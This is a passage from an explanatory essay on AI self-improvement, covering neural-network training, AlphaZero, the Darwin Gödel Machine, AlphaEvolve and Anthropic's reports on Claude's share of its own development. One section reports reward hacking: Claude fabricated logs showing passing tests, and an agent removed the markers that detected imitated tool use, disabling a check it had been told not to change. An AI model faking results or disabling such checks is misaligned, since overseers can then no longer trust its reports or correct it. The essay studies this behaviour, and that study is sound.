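The software then works backwards through the network to calculate how each weight affected the scores, and shifts each weight slightly to reduce the error. Suppose one weight is multiplied by an internal activity of 2 and the product is added to the score for "jelly". The software multiplies the error signal by that activity (−0.8 × 2 = −1.6) and subtracts a fraction of the result, say a tenth, from the weight. The weight rises by 0.16, so the score for "jelly" rises by 0.16 × 2 = 0.32. The table shows what happens if "bread" and "honey" each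 have one such weight too and nothing else changes.

| Token | Probability before | Error signal | Change in score | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| jelly | 0.20 | −0.8 | +0.32 | 0.29 |
| bread | 0.50 | +0.5 | −0.20 | 0.43 |
| honey | 0.30 | +0.3 | −0.12 | 0.28 |

Real training adjusts all the weights together, usually in much smaller steps, and averages the error over many passages. The procedure is the same when the next word is Bengali. After enough steps, the weights enable the model to use Bengali grammar and vocabulary, although no step was designed to teach either.

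Google's engineers supplied the text, designed the network, set the objective of predicting the next token and the rule for changing the weights, and decided when to stop training. Nobody wrote the resulting weights, but they mostly determine the language model's output, as a programmer's instructions do in ordinary software, which is why people describe learning as self-programming.

The "self" in "self-programming" is harder to justify. In the example, the model supplied only the probabilities, and separate software did the rest.

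Self-taught people also depend on others. A self-taught pianist usually plays music that other people wrote, but she chooses what to practise and notices her own wrong notes, and PaLM did neither. Saying that PaLM taught itself also leaves out the people who wrote the Bengali text it learned from.

### Programs that learned from their own games

"Taught itself" is a better description of AlphaGo Zero, a version of the Go program AlphaGo that used no human games. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, describes how the company DeepMind built it. A network that starts with random weights takes in a board position and outputs a probability for each move and an estimate of who will win. Before each move, a search program uses the network to explore 1,600 possible continuations, and usually finds a stronger move than the network would have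 chosen alone. The program plays both sides to the end, and the rules determine the winner.

Training then adjusts the weights to bring the network's move probabilities closer to the search's choices and its estimates closer to the actual results. The better network makes the next search stronger, which provides better training examples. The process can start from random play because even games between very weak players produce a winner, so the first games contain some information about which positions are good.

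After three days and 4.9 million games, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. It had rediscovered corner sequences that professionals use, and it came to prefer some previously unknown variations. But it was slow to learn "ladders", a way of capturing stones that human beginners learn early. The researchers also trained a similar network to predict the moves of human experts. That network predicted human moves better, but the self-taught program was beating it within a day of training.

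*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) extended the method to chess and shogi, or Japanese chess. The program, AlphaZero, played 100 games against Stockfish, a leading chess program, winning 28 and drawing the rest. In training, a win counted as 1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1, and part of the error was the square of the difference between the result and the program's earlier estimate. If AlphaZero rated a position at 0.4 and then lost, that part of the error was (−1 − 0.4)² = 1.96, compared with 0.16 for a draw.

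People gave both programs the complete rules, which the search needed to look ahead, and a definition of winning. AlphaGo Zero also used the fact that rotating or reflecting a Go board doesn't change the game. The table compares what people supplied to AlphaZero for chess with what they supplied to PaLM.

| | PaLM | AlphaZero |
|---|---|---|
| Data | 780 billion tokens of text | No human games; it played 44 million games against itself |
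| Objective | Predict the next token | Predict the search's moves and the result of the game |
| Update rule | Small changes to the weights that reduce the error | The same |
| Architecture | A transformer | A network laid out to fit the board, and a search that uses the rules |
| Stopping point | After the 780 billion tokens | After 700,000 updates |
| What nobody wrote | The weights | The weights |

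The main difference, shown in the first row, is that AlphaZero produced its own examples, so it helped teach itself in a way that PaLM did not in pretraining. This works in chess because the rules determine the result of any game. No similar rule determines whether a Bengali sentence is a good translation, and a model that had only its own output to learn from could not learn what Bengali speakers mean by their words.

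AlphaZero's skill was also narrow. The researchers trained a separate network for each game, and *Learning to Play* (2026) points out that a network trained for chess cannot play Go well. The method was general, but people had to apply it to each new game.

Scientific American's *Are We Seeing the First Steps Toward AI Superintelligence?* uses AlphaGo Zero to make the much larger idea of a machine intelligent enough to rewrite itself repeatedly seem less far-fetched. But AlphaGo Zero's weights changed while its learning rule, search method and network design stayed as the engineers had left them. Unlike systems that edit their own code, it did not rewrite its program.

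### Can a machine exceed its programmer?

People were arguing about this long before neural networks could play Go. In 1843, Ada Lovelace published notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage had designed but never completed. She wrote that it had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and could do whatever people knew how to order it to perform. She thought it could still solve a formula that nobody had worked out, as long as somebody knew the series of operations.

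PaLM meets that condition only in the sense that Google's engineers knew the steps for training a network. They did not know a set of steps for translating Bengali that they could have written down instead.

In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, the mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960) rejected the view that only what people have put into a machine can come out of it. He argued that machines "can and do transcend some of the limitations of their designers". His evidence was a type of program that learned to play checkers and, after 10 to 20 hours, could defeat its programmer.

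Arthur Samuel of IBM, who had written the best-known program of this kind, disagreed. In a reply in *Science* that September (excerpted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*), he wrote that a machine has no will and that "nothing comes out which has not been put in", except when it malfunctions. In his view, any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's or follow from them. According to Freethink's *AI doomerism isn’t new. Meet the original alarmist*, newspapers covered both Wiener's warnings and IBM's reassurance.

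The two men agreed about what the program could do. In 1959, Samuel had reported that a computer could learn to play better checkers than the person who wrote its program. His program looked a few moves ahead and scored each resulting position by adding up features, such as the difference in pieces, each multiplied by a weight for its importance. Samuel supplied a list of possible features, and the program learned the weights from experience.

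Whether Samuel was right that the program produced only what he had put in depends on what "put in" means. If it covers everything that follows from the program and its games, he was right, but then no program could be a counterexample. If it means that the programmer must already have the knowledge, he was wrong, because his program found a better weighting than he could have given it.

Samuel's argument was stronger on goals. He had told the program that having more pieces than the opponent was good. He noted that if he had reversed the sign of that term, the program would have played to lose its pieces, and learning would only have made it better at losing them. Wiener did not deny that people set the goal, but he worried that they would set it badly and find out too late, like the owner of a bottle factory who programs it for maximum productivity and goes bankrupt with a huge stock of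 unsold bottles.

In comments on an earlier paper by Wiener, Samuel (1981) still called Wiener's fears largely unjustified. He also thought Wiener had been too quick in 1952 to deny that machines would soon translate between languages without human help.

### Why "programmed by people" is misleading too

Samuel's view was easier to hold about his own program than it is about PaLM. He had chosen the features, so he could look up how heavily each one counted in the program. He distinguished this approach from training a large, general network by reward and punishment, which he thought was a long way from practical use. PaLM belongs to that second tradition, and its weights are not labelled with what they represent.

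The same contrast exists in chess. The version of Stockfish that AlphaZero played evaluated positions using features that people had designed, such as the value of each piece and the safety of the king. If it overvalued bishops, a programmer could find the number responsible and change it. Engineers can't correct PaLM's mistranslation of a Bengali proverb this way, because nobody wrote a line of code that caused it. They can instead train the model on more Bengali and test it again. Researchers can sometimes edit a single fact, as they did with the location of the Eiffel Tower, but nobody could write out the weights for a whole language.

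The best defence of "taught itself" is that "programmed" would also mislead, since nobody decided how PaLM should translate Bengali and nobody could explain its method. Pichai told *60 Minutes* that people in the field call part of how these systems work a "black box", because they cannot always tell why a model gave a particular answer. Wiener had predicted in 1960 that designers of learning machines would lose an effective understanding of how the machines reach their conclusions. "Google trained PaLM on text that included Bengali, and it learned to translate" is more accurate than either "taught itself" or "programmed".

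Bender worried that talk of mysterious abilities makes it harder to regulate AI companies and lets them shift responsibility onto their systems. The difficulty of understanding PaLM's weights does not excuse the error in the broadcast, because Google's researchers had already published the percentage of its training text that was in Bengali.

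## The Darwin Gödel Machine: a program that edits its own code

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, a language model with fixed weights edits the code of its own harness. When AlphaGo Zero taught itself Go, by contrast, training changed only its weights. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) report in *Darwin Gödel Machine* that the system more than doubled its scores on two programming tests. Sakana AI, a company that took part in the research, describes the system in its announcement, *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, as AI that "improves itself by rewriting its own code".

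### One cycle

A run begins with a single agent, made up of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and a short Python program that gives the model two tools. One tool runs commands, and the other views or overwrites whole files. This agent is the first entry in an archive. The system then runs 80 cycles, each producing one new agent.

A cycle starts with the choice of a parent from the archive. The choice is random, but it favours agents that score well and have few working children. Each agent's chance is proportional to this weight:

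weight = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−10 × (score − 0.5))) × 1 ÷ (1 + number of working children)

Suppose one agent solves 50% of the test tasks and has four working children, while another solves 40% and has none. Their weights are 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10 and 0.27 × 1 = 0.27, so the system is almost three times as likely to pick the weaker agent, which it has not yet explored.

A separate model, OpenAI's o1, then reads the log of a task that the parent failed. It proposes one general improvement to the parent's code and writes it up as a request to a software engineer. The parent carries out the request on its own code, as it would any other programming job, and the result is a new agent.

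Next, the system tests the new agent on a benchmark, either SWE-bench or Polyglot. SWE-bench consists of real problems from open-source Python projects, and an agent solves one if its changes pass tests it cannot see. Polyglot consists of shorter exercises in several programming languages. On SWE-bench, a new agent first gets 10 tasks to check whether it can still edit code. If it can, it gets 50 more, and the most promising agents get another 140.

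The new agent enters the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores lower than its parent. About half of the new agents met this condition in the SWE-bench run, and the system discarded the rest. Keeping the weaker ones was useful, because two of the best agent's ancestors had scored lower than their own parents.

### How much it improved, and why

The first agent solved 20% of the SWE-bench tasks, and the best one after 80 cycles solved 50%. On Polyglot, the score rose from 14% to 38% on the 50 tasks that the search used. The rise from the first agent to the best was smaller on the whole of Polyglot, from 14.2% to 30.7%. A smaller gain is normal, because an agent that scores highest out of dozens on 50 tasks has probably also been lucky. The SWE-bench scores come only from tasks that the search used, so they may also be a little high.

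The improvements were ordinary software engineering. They let the system's agents view part of a file, replace a single passage, make several attempts at a task and have a model pick the best one. The details made a large difference. Of two agents that resulted from suggestions to make editing more precise, one had the old editing command with many new options and scored 23.3%. The other had a simpler command that replaces a passage only if it occurs exactly once in the file. It scored 40.5%, although it also started from a more advanced parent.

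Zhang and colleagues ran reduced versions of the system to find out which parts mattered.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot (50 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| First agent, before any changes | 20% | 14% |
| No archive, only the latest working agent | 23% | 14% |
| First agent edits all the others | 39% | 28% |
| Best agent is always the parent | 39.7% | 30% |
| Full system | 50% | 38% |

The run most relevant to self-improvement used the first agent to edit all the others, so improvements to later agents could not improve the editing. The SWE-bench score still rose by 19 points, compared with 30 for the full system. Most of the gain therefore did not require recursion. A fixed editor achieved it by trying many changes and testing them on a benchmark.

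The other 11 points are evidence that improved agents were also better at improving agents. So is the share of new agents that could still edit code, which was 51% in the full system and 32.5% when the first agent did all the editing. But the full system also cost more to run on SWE-bench, about $22,000 compared with $10,000. Three runs of the full system on Polyglot gave similar scores, averaging 40.7%, but Zhang and colleagues report no repeats of the reduced versions.

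One possible flaw is that o1 saw SWE-bench's hidden tests when it proposed improvements, so answers could have leaked into the harness. The researchers read the changes and found no sign of this. Better evidence comes from Polyglot, a benchmark that wasn't used to develop the best SWE-bench agent. That agent solved 28.9% of Polyglot's tasks, twice as many as the first agent.

The harness from the SWE-bench run also worked with a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose score rose from 19% to 59.5%. The harness from the Polyglot run, which the researchers had tested with OpenAI's o3-mini, helped other models much less, raising Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score only from 35.6% to 36.8%. Zhang and colleagues count both results as evidence that the improvements are general, but a gain of about one point is weak evidence.

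### What the system could and could not change

| Part | Could the system change it? |
|---|---|
| The agents' tools, instructions and way of working | Yes |
| The weights of the language models | No |
| The step in which o1 diagnoses failures | No |
| The benchmarks and their scoring | No |
| The rules for choosing parents and keeping new agents | No |

So "rewriting its own code" is accurate for the harness, but an agent's edits produce a separate program, and the parent stays unchanged in the archive. "Darwin" therefore describes the system better than "Gödel Machine" does. Live-SWE-Agent, described in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), is closer to the popular idea of a program that rewrites itself, because it changes its tools while working on a task.

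The rules for choosing parents are also code, so an agent could in principle edit them. Zhang and colleagues left them fixed because searching for better rules would have taken far more computation. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), the systems Gödel Agent and Hyperagents can edit the procedure they use to modify themselves.

### A perfect score without solving the problem

During the coding runs, Claude sometimes didn't run its tests and instead wrote out, as plain text, a test command and made-up results in which every test passed. This text became part of Claude's input, so it carried on as if its code worked. Sakana AI lists this as reward hacking, but a made-up log could not raise the SWE-bench score by itself, because the benchmark runs its own tests.

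A clearer case arose when the researchers set the system to fix this problem. Their harness put special markers in the log whenever the model used a tool. If the markers also appeared in text that the model had written, the model was imitating tool use. Agents scored up to 2 points, for logs without imitations and for actually using tools. One agent reached 1.67 by legitimate means. Another reached 2 after only two rounds of changes, because the second round removed the markers. The model could still invent results, but the detector could no longer catch it.

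It is hard to tell whether the agent that made this change was trying to cheat. The researchers had hidden the detector's code from it, and its only comment on the change was "Use structured format instead of text markers", so it may have disabled the detector by accident while tidying up. But it had instructions not to change the markers. The researchers also found that such tricks were more common when agents could see the detector's code, which suggests that some agents used what they knew about the detector.

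The system selects agents by score, and disabling the detector gives the same score as solving the problem, so it would have favoured the change in either case. The researchers read the archive's record of code changes and found that the agent had disabled the detector.

### Schmidhuber's Gödel machine

The system takes the other half of its name from a much stricter design. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, described a program that would rewrite itself only after proving that the change was useful. One part of the program works on its task while another, the proof searcher, looks for possible rewrites and for proofs about them. The searcher starts from axioms that describe the hardware, the program's own code, what it can assume about its surroundings, and a utility function, such as the total reward it expects over its lifetime. The program carries out a rewrite once it has proved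 that:

expected utility of rewriting now > expected utility of continuing to search

The right-hand side accounts for the possibility that further searching might turn up an even better rewrite. A proof therefore shows both that the new version beats the old one and that waiting for something better is not worthwhile. Some proofs could be quite easy. If a rewrite takes a second and doubles the speed of a routine that the machine will use for years, the machine does not need to calculate either utility exactly to show which is higher.

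A Gödel machine could rewrite any part of its software, including the proof searcher. It could also replace its utility function, but only if the replacement was better according to the old one.

A Gödel machine cannot adopt an improvement unless it can prove that the change helps. The logician Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that any consistent formal system that covers arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, so even a machine with unlimited time would miss some useful rewrites. A more practical obstacle for a coding agent is that the value of a new editing command depends on how Claude 3.5 Sonnet responds to it, and nobody knows how to derive that from axioms. Zhang and colleagues therefore replaced the proof with a test. Their system can find improvements that a Gödel machine would miss, but a higher test score does not guarantee a better agent.

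### AlphaEvolve and Google's own computers

Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) describes a system that applies a similar cycle to programs other than itself. Gemini models propose changes to a program, an evaluator runs and scores the result, and a database keeps the better versions for later rounds. According to *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), the user typically supplies the evaluator.

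Google has used several of AlphaEvolve's results in its own operations. One is a rule for scheduling work in its data centres, which frees up an average of 0.7% of the company's computing capacity worldwide. Another is a better way of dividing up large matrix multiplications, which made one component of Gemini's training software 23% faster and shortened Gemini's training by 1%. AlphaEvolve itself runs on Gemini models, so it has helped to train the kind of model it uses.

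This feedback loop is real but, judging by these figures, weak. A component that runs 23% faster takes about 19% less time (1 − 1/1.23 = 0.19). If that saved 1% of the total, the component had taken up about 5% of training time (0.01 ÷ 0.19 = 0.05). Eliminating it entirely would have saved no more than that 5%, so any larger saving has to come from other components. Faster training doesn't make Gemini better at proposing programs unless Google uses the time it saves to train a better model.

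The loop has since become more routine. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reports that the company regularly uses the system to help design its next TPU chips, which run AI models. In two days, the system also found better rules for managing fast memory, work that had taken people months. Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist for AI, described the chip work as "TPU brains helping design next-generation TPU bodies". In these examples, AlphaEvolve improved the software and hardware that Google uses to build models, whereas the Darwin Gödel Machine improved its own agents.

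### Who or what decides that a version is better

The survey by Chen and colleagues divides self-improvement into two kinds. In bounded self-refinement, a system improves against a fixed external evaluator. In open-ended self-improvement, it also changes the standard by which it judges improvement. By this definition, the Darwin Gödel Machine's search is bounded, since the benchmarks never change. Zhang and colleagues call the search "open-ended" in a different sense, because it keeps exploring from many different agents.

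Chen and colleagues also rank evaluators by how far one can trust them.

| Evaluator | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Formal verifier | A program that checks mathematical proofs | Covers few kinds of task |
| Running the result | SWE-bench's tests | Code can pass the tests and still be wrong |
| Trained judge | A model that reviews research papers | Limited by its own competence, and open to manipulation |
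| Self-assessment | A model's confidence in its answer | Easiest to manipulate |

Chen and colleagues noticed that, in the papers they surveyed, the systems with the strongest results tended to have evaluators near the top of this list. They don't present this pattern as a measured law. It may partly reflect the tasks, because mathematics and programming suit current models and are easy to check.

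An experiment they cite illustrates the item at the bottom of the list. Researchers had models from three companies criticise and revise their own answers ten times without outside information. The amount of change in each revision fell by 55% over the ten rounds, and the revisions mostly reworded what was there. A single outside check in the third round got the models making progress again.

A fixed benchmark no longer distinguishes between agents once they all solve nearly everything or have learned its quirks. The Red Queen Gödel Machine, a later system in the survey, therefore develops its evaluators along with its agents. The researchers could call the removal of the markers a failure because they had a standard that the system could not edit. If a system can rewrite its standard too, someone needs another way to tell whether it has improved the test or just made it easier.

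Chen and colleagues describe one promising case, A-Evolve-Training, which ran the later stages of a model's training for several weeks without human involvement. At one point its internal test scores reached new highs while its results on an outside measure did not change. The system then treated a high internal score as a reason to reject a version. It could do this only because it still had the outside measure, and people had chosen its overall objective.

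### Why no automatic check can be perfect

*The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) proves that no automatic check can accept every real improvement and reject every false one if programs may run for any length of time.

Their proof uses a simple score. A program scores 1 if it outputs 1 on a particular input, and 0 if it outputs anything else or runs forever. The check compares the current program with a proposed replacement, and must always finish by accepting or rejecting the replacement. Avoiding only one kind of error is trivial, since the check could reject everything to avoid accepting false improvements, or accept everything to avoid missing real ones.

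Suppose that some check could do both. Let the current program be one that outputs 0, so its score is 0. Now propose a replacement, *q*, that works like this:

1. It runs the check on the current program and *q* itself.
2. If the check accepts *q*, it outputs 0.
3. If the check rejects *q*, it outputs 1.

A theorem by the mathematician Stephen Kleene guarantees that a program can refer to its own code in this way. If the check accepts *q*, then *q* scores 0, so the check has accepted a program that is not an improvement. If the check rejects *q*, then *q* scores 1, so the check has rejected a real improvement. The check is wrong in both cases, which contradicts the assumption that it is always right.

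Randomizing the check does not help. If a check that tosses coins were wrong at most a third of the time on any pair of programs, another program could work through every possible sequence of tosses and adopt the more common verdict. That program would always be right, which is impossible by the theorem. Keeping the check secret makes *q* harder to write, but *q* still exists. The theorem does not cover checks that consult a person.

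Moser and colleagues acknowledge that this part of their result is close to Rice's theorem of 1953, by which no program can decide every case of a non-trivial question about what programs do. The theorem rules out a check guaranteed to work in every case, but it does not show that self-improvement or useful checks are impossible. Nobody has much reason to write *q*, and a check could fail on *q* but work well on every change that a coding agent is likely to propose. A Gödel machine with sound axioms stays within the theorem's limit. It never accepts a false improvement, but Moser and colleagues show that a check based on proofs must miss infinitely many real ones.

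### How a score can rise while results get worse

Practical systems avoid the problem with *q* by setting limits. Suppose a check considers a fixed number of proposals, runs each program for at most a million steps, and counts only answers that arrive in time. It can then try every proposal and compare the scores, so it always finishes and is always right about this limited score. The trick behind *q* no longer works, because *q* would have to run the whole check before answering, and that includes running *q* for up to a million steps. So *q* runs out of time and scores 0, and the check correctly rejects it.

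But being right about the limited score doesn't guarantee being right about what people want. Moser and colleagues show this with a construction that needs no self-reference or cheating. In a small version, an agent has six tasks and a limit of ten minutes for each. At first it solves all six correctly but takes twelve minutes on each, so its measured score is 0. Each update makes the agent fast enough on one task but causes it to fail another.

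| Version | Correct within ten minutes (measured score) | Correct but too slow | Wrong | Correct in total (true score) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| After one update | 1 | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| After two updates | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| After three updates | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |

The check accepts every update because the measured score rises each time, even though the number of tasks the agent can actually solve falls by half overall. With a fifteen-minute limit, the measured scores would have been 6, 5, 4 and 3, and the check would have rejected the first update. Moser and colleagues therefore recommend using a quick test in each round and occasionally repeating the evaluation with a longer time limit.

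The Darwin Gödel Machine also worked under strict time limits and with small sets of tasks, so it could have drifted in a similar way. The test on the whole of Polyglot partly checked for this by adding tasks, but it didn't allow more time. The measured gain fell from 24 percentage points to 16.5, so most of the improvement was real.

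## Claude writing most of Anthropic's code: is that AI building itself?

The Darwin Gödel Machine improved its harness but left the language model inside it unchanged. AI companies now also use models to help build new models. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, reports that by May, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code added to the company's main codebase. The share was in the low single digits before Anthropic released a preview of its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025.

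Whether the title is accurate depends on what goes into building a model besides code, and on what "itself" refers to.

### What Anthropic counted

The 80% figure is a share of lines of code. Anthropic thinks it is conservative because its method misses some lines Claude wrote, and because other software generated some of the remaining lines. The company's leaders had estimated 90% or more, but they included scripts and experimental code.

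The percentage of lines Claude writes doesn't measure how much of the work it does. If an engineer spends a morning deciding what a program should do and Claude then writes all 500 lines, Claude's share of the lines is 100%. The 80% also includes code that has little to do with new models. In April, for example, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of API errors (failures when one program sends a request to another) by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. Fixes like these make a company's software more reliable but do not make its models more capable.

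Anthropic also reported that the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. It said the figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures quantity and not quality. In a March poll of 130 employees on its research teams, the median estimate was that they produced about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as they would have without any AI. Anthropic expected the true gain to be somewhat lower, partly because developers can overestimate how much AI helps them.

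One of the company's regular tests is closer to building models. Claude receives code that trains a small model and has to make it run as fast as possible while passing the same checks. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make the code four times as fast. Claude Opus 4 made it about three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. These results show how much better Claude has become at a task with a fixed goal and a clear measure of success. The multiples depend on how inefficient the original code is, so they do not mean that Anthropic can train its real models 52 times as fast.

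There is no such measure of how well a model chooses what to do next in an investigation. To test this, Anthropic picked 129 moments from sessions in which its researchers had worked with Claude on open-ended problems, such as finding out why a training run kept crashing. At each of these moments, the researcher had taken a detour. Anthropic showed various models the session up to that point and asked what they would do next. Another Claude model, which could see how the session had turned out, then judged whether the tested model or the researcher had the better idea. Mythos Preview won 64% of the time, compared with 51% for Claude Opus 4.5, the company's best model the previous November.

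The test was not a fair contest, because the researchers had made a poor choice at all of these moments. Anthropic acknowledged this and reported a second test in a footnote, using 127 moments at which the researcher's next step had been strong. The models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time in that test, which suggests that the judge was not simply favouring suggestions from Claude. If Mythos Preview's rates were 64% and 20%, it would beat the researchers more than half the time overall only if more than two-thirds of their decisions were poor (0.64 × 0.68 + 0.20 × 0.32 = 0.50). That is unlikely among people who are good at their jobs. The 64% is therefore evidence that newer models give better advice to a researcher who has gone wrong, but weaker evidence that they could replace the researcher.

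### What it means for Claude to "lead" research

In September, Anthropic published a more direct measure in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging*, Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February.

"Leads" is a level on a scale created by the research group Epoch AI. The scale runs from AL0, with no AI involvement, to AL5, with no human involvement.

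| Level | What the AI does | Share of Anthropic's AI research and development |
|---|---|---|
| AL5, fully autonomous | Finds a problem, works out a solution, tests it and deploys it without a person | None in any area measured |
| AL4, "leads" | Completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises | 26% |
| AL3, "collaborates" | Does large parts of a task under close human direction | More than 64% |
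| AL0 to AL2 | Less than this, or nothing | Less than 10% |

Anthropic uses "lead" in a narrower sense than usual. A scientist who leads a project has normally helped to choose it and can abandon it. Claude leads a task in Anthropic's sense if a researcher types "find out why this training run is slow and fix it" and Claude does most of the remaining work.

The company based its figures on internal records such as Slack messages, so someone or something had to judge from those records how much each contributor did. It is also hard to list everything that AI research involves. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* divides the work into more than sixty tasks in six categories, and calls this a first attempt that may have missed some. Even a perfect count would not show how much each task mattered, since one good idea can contribute more to a new model than a hundred routine repairs.

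### How much faster Anthropic's models are improving

Tom's Hardware pointed out in *Anthropic warns AI self-improvement could end in lost human control* that Anthropic's June report did not separate Claude's contribution to recent progress from those of computing power, data and human-led research. METR tried to separate them. Between August and October, it examined Anthropic's internal data, including results for unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees. It published its findings in November as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*.

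METR relied partly on an index that combines many benchmark results into one score. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes the main result, which is that the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. After also considering other evidence, METR judged that the pace of Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled, though it would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3.

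METR was confident that faster growth in computing power for training had not caused the acceleration. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributed about 80% of it to the use of AI, while stressing that this number is very uncertain. If the contributions add up, AI accounts for about 0.7 of the extra 0.9, and without AI, Anthropic would have progressed about 1.2 times as fast as before.

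Anthropic's employees gave much higher estimates of how much AI helped them. In informal Slack polls, those using the company's most capable internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, because employees put little effort into them and because speeding up individual employees does not speed up the whole company as much.

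Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that Anthropic mentions in its June report, explains how a large gain in some tasks can produce a much smaller gain overall:

overall speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − *p*) + *p* ÷ *s*)

Here *p* is the share of the original working time that AI speeds up, and *s* is how many times faster that part becomes. Suppose AI makes 55% of the work 12 times as fast and leaves the rest as it was. The whole job then goes about twice as fast (1 ÷ (0.45 + 0.046) = 2.0). If AI did that 55% instantly, the job would still go only 2.2 times as fast. To go much faster, the company would have to use AI for the remaining 45% as well. Anthropic has already reached this kind of limit, because Claude can now write code faster than people can review it.

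METR found that AI was speeding up research mainly by assisting people, but it saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon play a larger part. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, described METR's conclusions in a statement included in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He wrote that AI cannot yet, on its own, make the most important contributions to training models.

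There are two reasons to be cautious about the 1.9 figure. The index covers tasks whose results are easy to check, and models may be improving more slowly at other tasks. METR also noted that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look more exceptional than it is.

More seriously, outsiders cannot check most of the reasoning. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from the report, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. It also turned down a few of METR's requests for data, according to The Indian Express. McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to verify, but argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up could help other companies go faster too.

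Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public, so it had a reason to appear to be making fast progress. But KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* notes that METR concluded the company's public report in August had understated the acceleration. One would not expect that from a company exaggerating for investors. METR accepts no payment for its evaluations, although AI companies give it access to their models. Mowshowitz adds that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, so it is less likely that they just found what they were looking for.

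### Who does what

Building a new model involves much more than writing code. The table shows who does each part of the work, based on what Anthropic and OpenAI have published.

| Step | Who does it |
|---|---|
| Choosing the goal | People |
| Writing the code | At Anthropic, mostly Claude, while engineers direct and review |
| Running experiments | Increasingly agents, for goals that people have set |
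| Calculating the new weights | A training algorithm |
| Judging the results | Automatic tests, AI reviewers and people |
| Approving large training runs and releases | People |

The division of work is clearest at the beginning and the end. Anthropic says Claude is still much worse than people at choosing goals, in both engineering and research. OpenAI's account is similar. It estimates that its research organisation gets 3.1 working days of effort from agents for every eight hours that people work, but Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that the agents rarely did high-level planning. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) says people set the priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. After the attack on Hugging Face, for example, OpenAI paused some of its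 reinforcement learning while it improved security.

Judging results is changing more. At Anthropic, a Claude reviewer reads every proposed code change before it can enter the codebase. When the company ran this reviewer on old changes, it found that the reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past failures of its chatbot's website. Human engineers had written that code and missed those bugs. But when Claude reviews code that Claude wrote, the reviewer may miss the same kinds of mistakes as the author. Claude also judged the sessions behind another Anthropic figure, a 76% success rate on the most open-ended coding tasks.

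The number of agents also limits how much people can supervise them. In August, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. An automatic monitor checked every action before it took effect and blocked over 20,000 of more than a billion decisions that month, or about one in 47,000. A separate system flagged around 100,000 transcripts a week for further automatic review, and passed about 50 of them to people. A researcher may check the result of a task that Claude led, but nobody reads most of the steps that produced it.

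So people could hold every position of authority in the table and still know less and less about how the work gets done. Their approval would be worth less if they relied on a summary that the same model had written.

### Competing definitions of recursive self-improvement

The idea that machines might take over all of these steps goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good. In 1965, he argued that a machine far better than people at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines, and would therefore set off an "intelligence explosion".

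Anthropic uses "recursive self-improvement" to mean an AI system fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor, which is close to AI building itself. The company says this has not happened yet. OpenAI uses the term more loosely, for AI that helps develop more capable AI, which can then contribute to further advances. It distinguishes this from "full" recursive self-improvement, which it says it does not yet know how to reach safely.

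The Los Angeles Times' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously* describes the same split across the industry. Some companies count any AI contribution to improving models as recursive self-improvement, while others require full autonomy. Elon Musk, whose company xAI makes the Grok models, said in March that each model "is built by the one before it", but added that the process was not yet fully automatic. Two companies in the same situation could therefore disagree about whether recursive self-improvement had begun, and both could be right by their own definitions.

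Under the looser definition, a model has helped to develop better AI if it finds one bug in the code that trains its successor. Under the stricter one, a company could automate nearly everything and still fall short. If Claude did all the work on a new model and an executive spent one afternoon deciding whether to release it, the company would not have reached full autonomy, but it would be much closer to Good's scenario than to Anthropic in 2024. The breakdown by steps is more informative than either definition because it shows which parts people still do.

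### What is the "self"?

When OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, it called the model "instrumental in creating itself". Its engineers had used early versions to debug the model's training, manage its deployment and diagnose test results.

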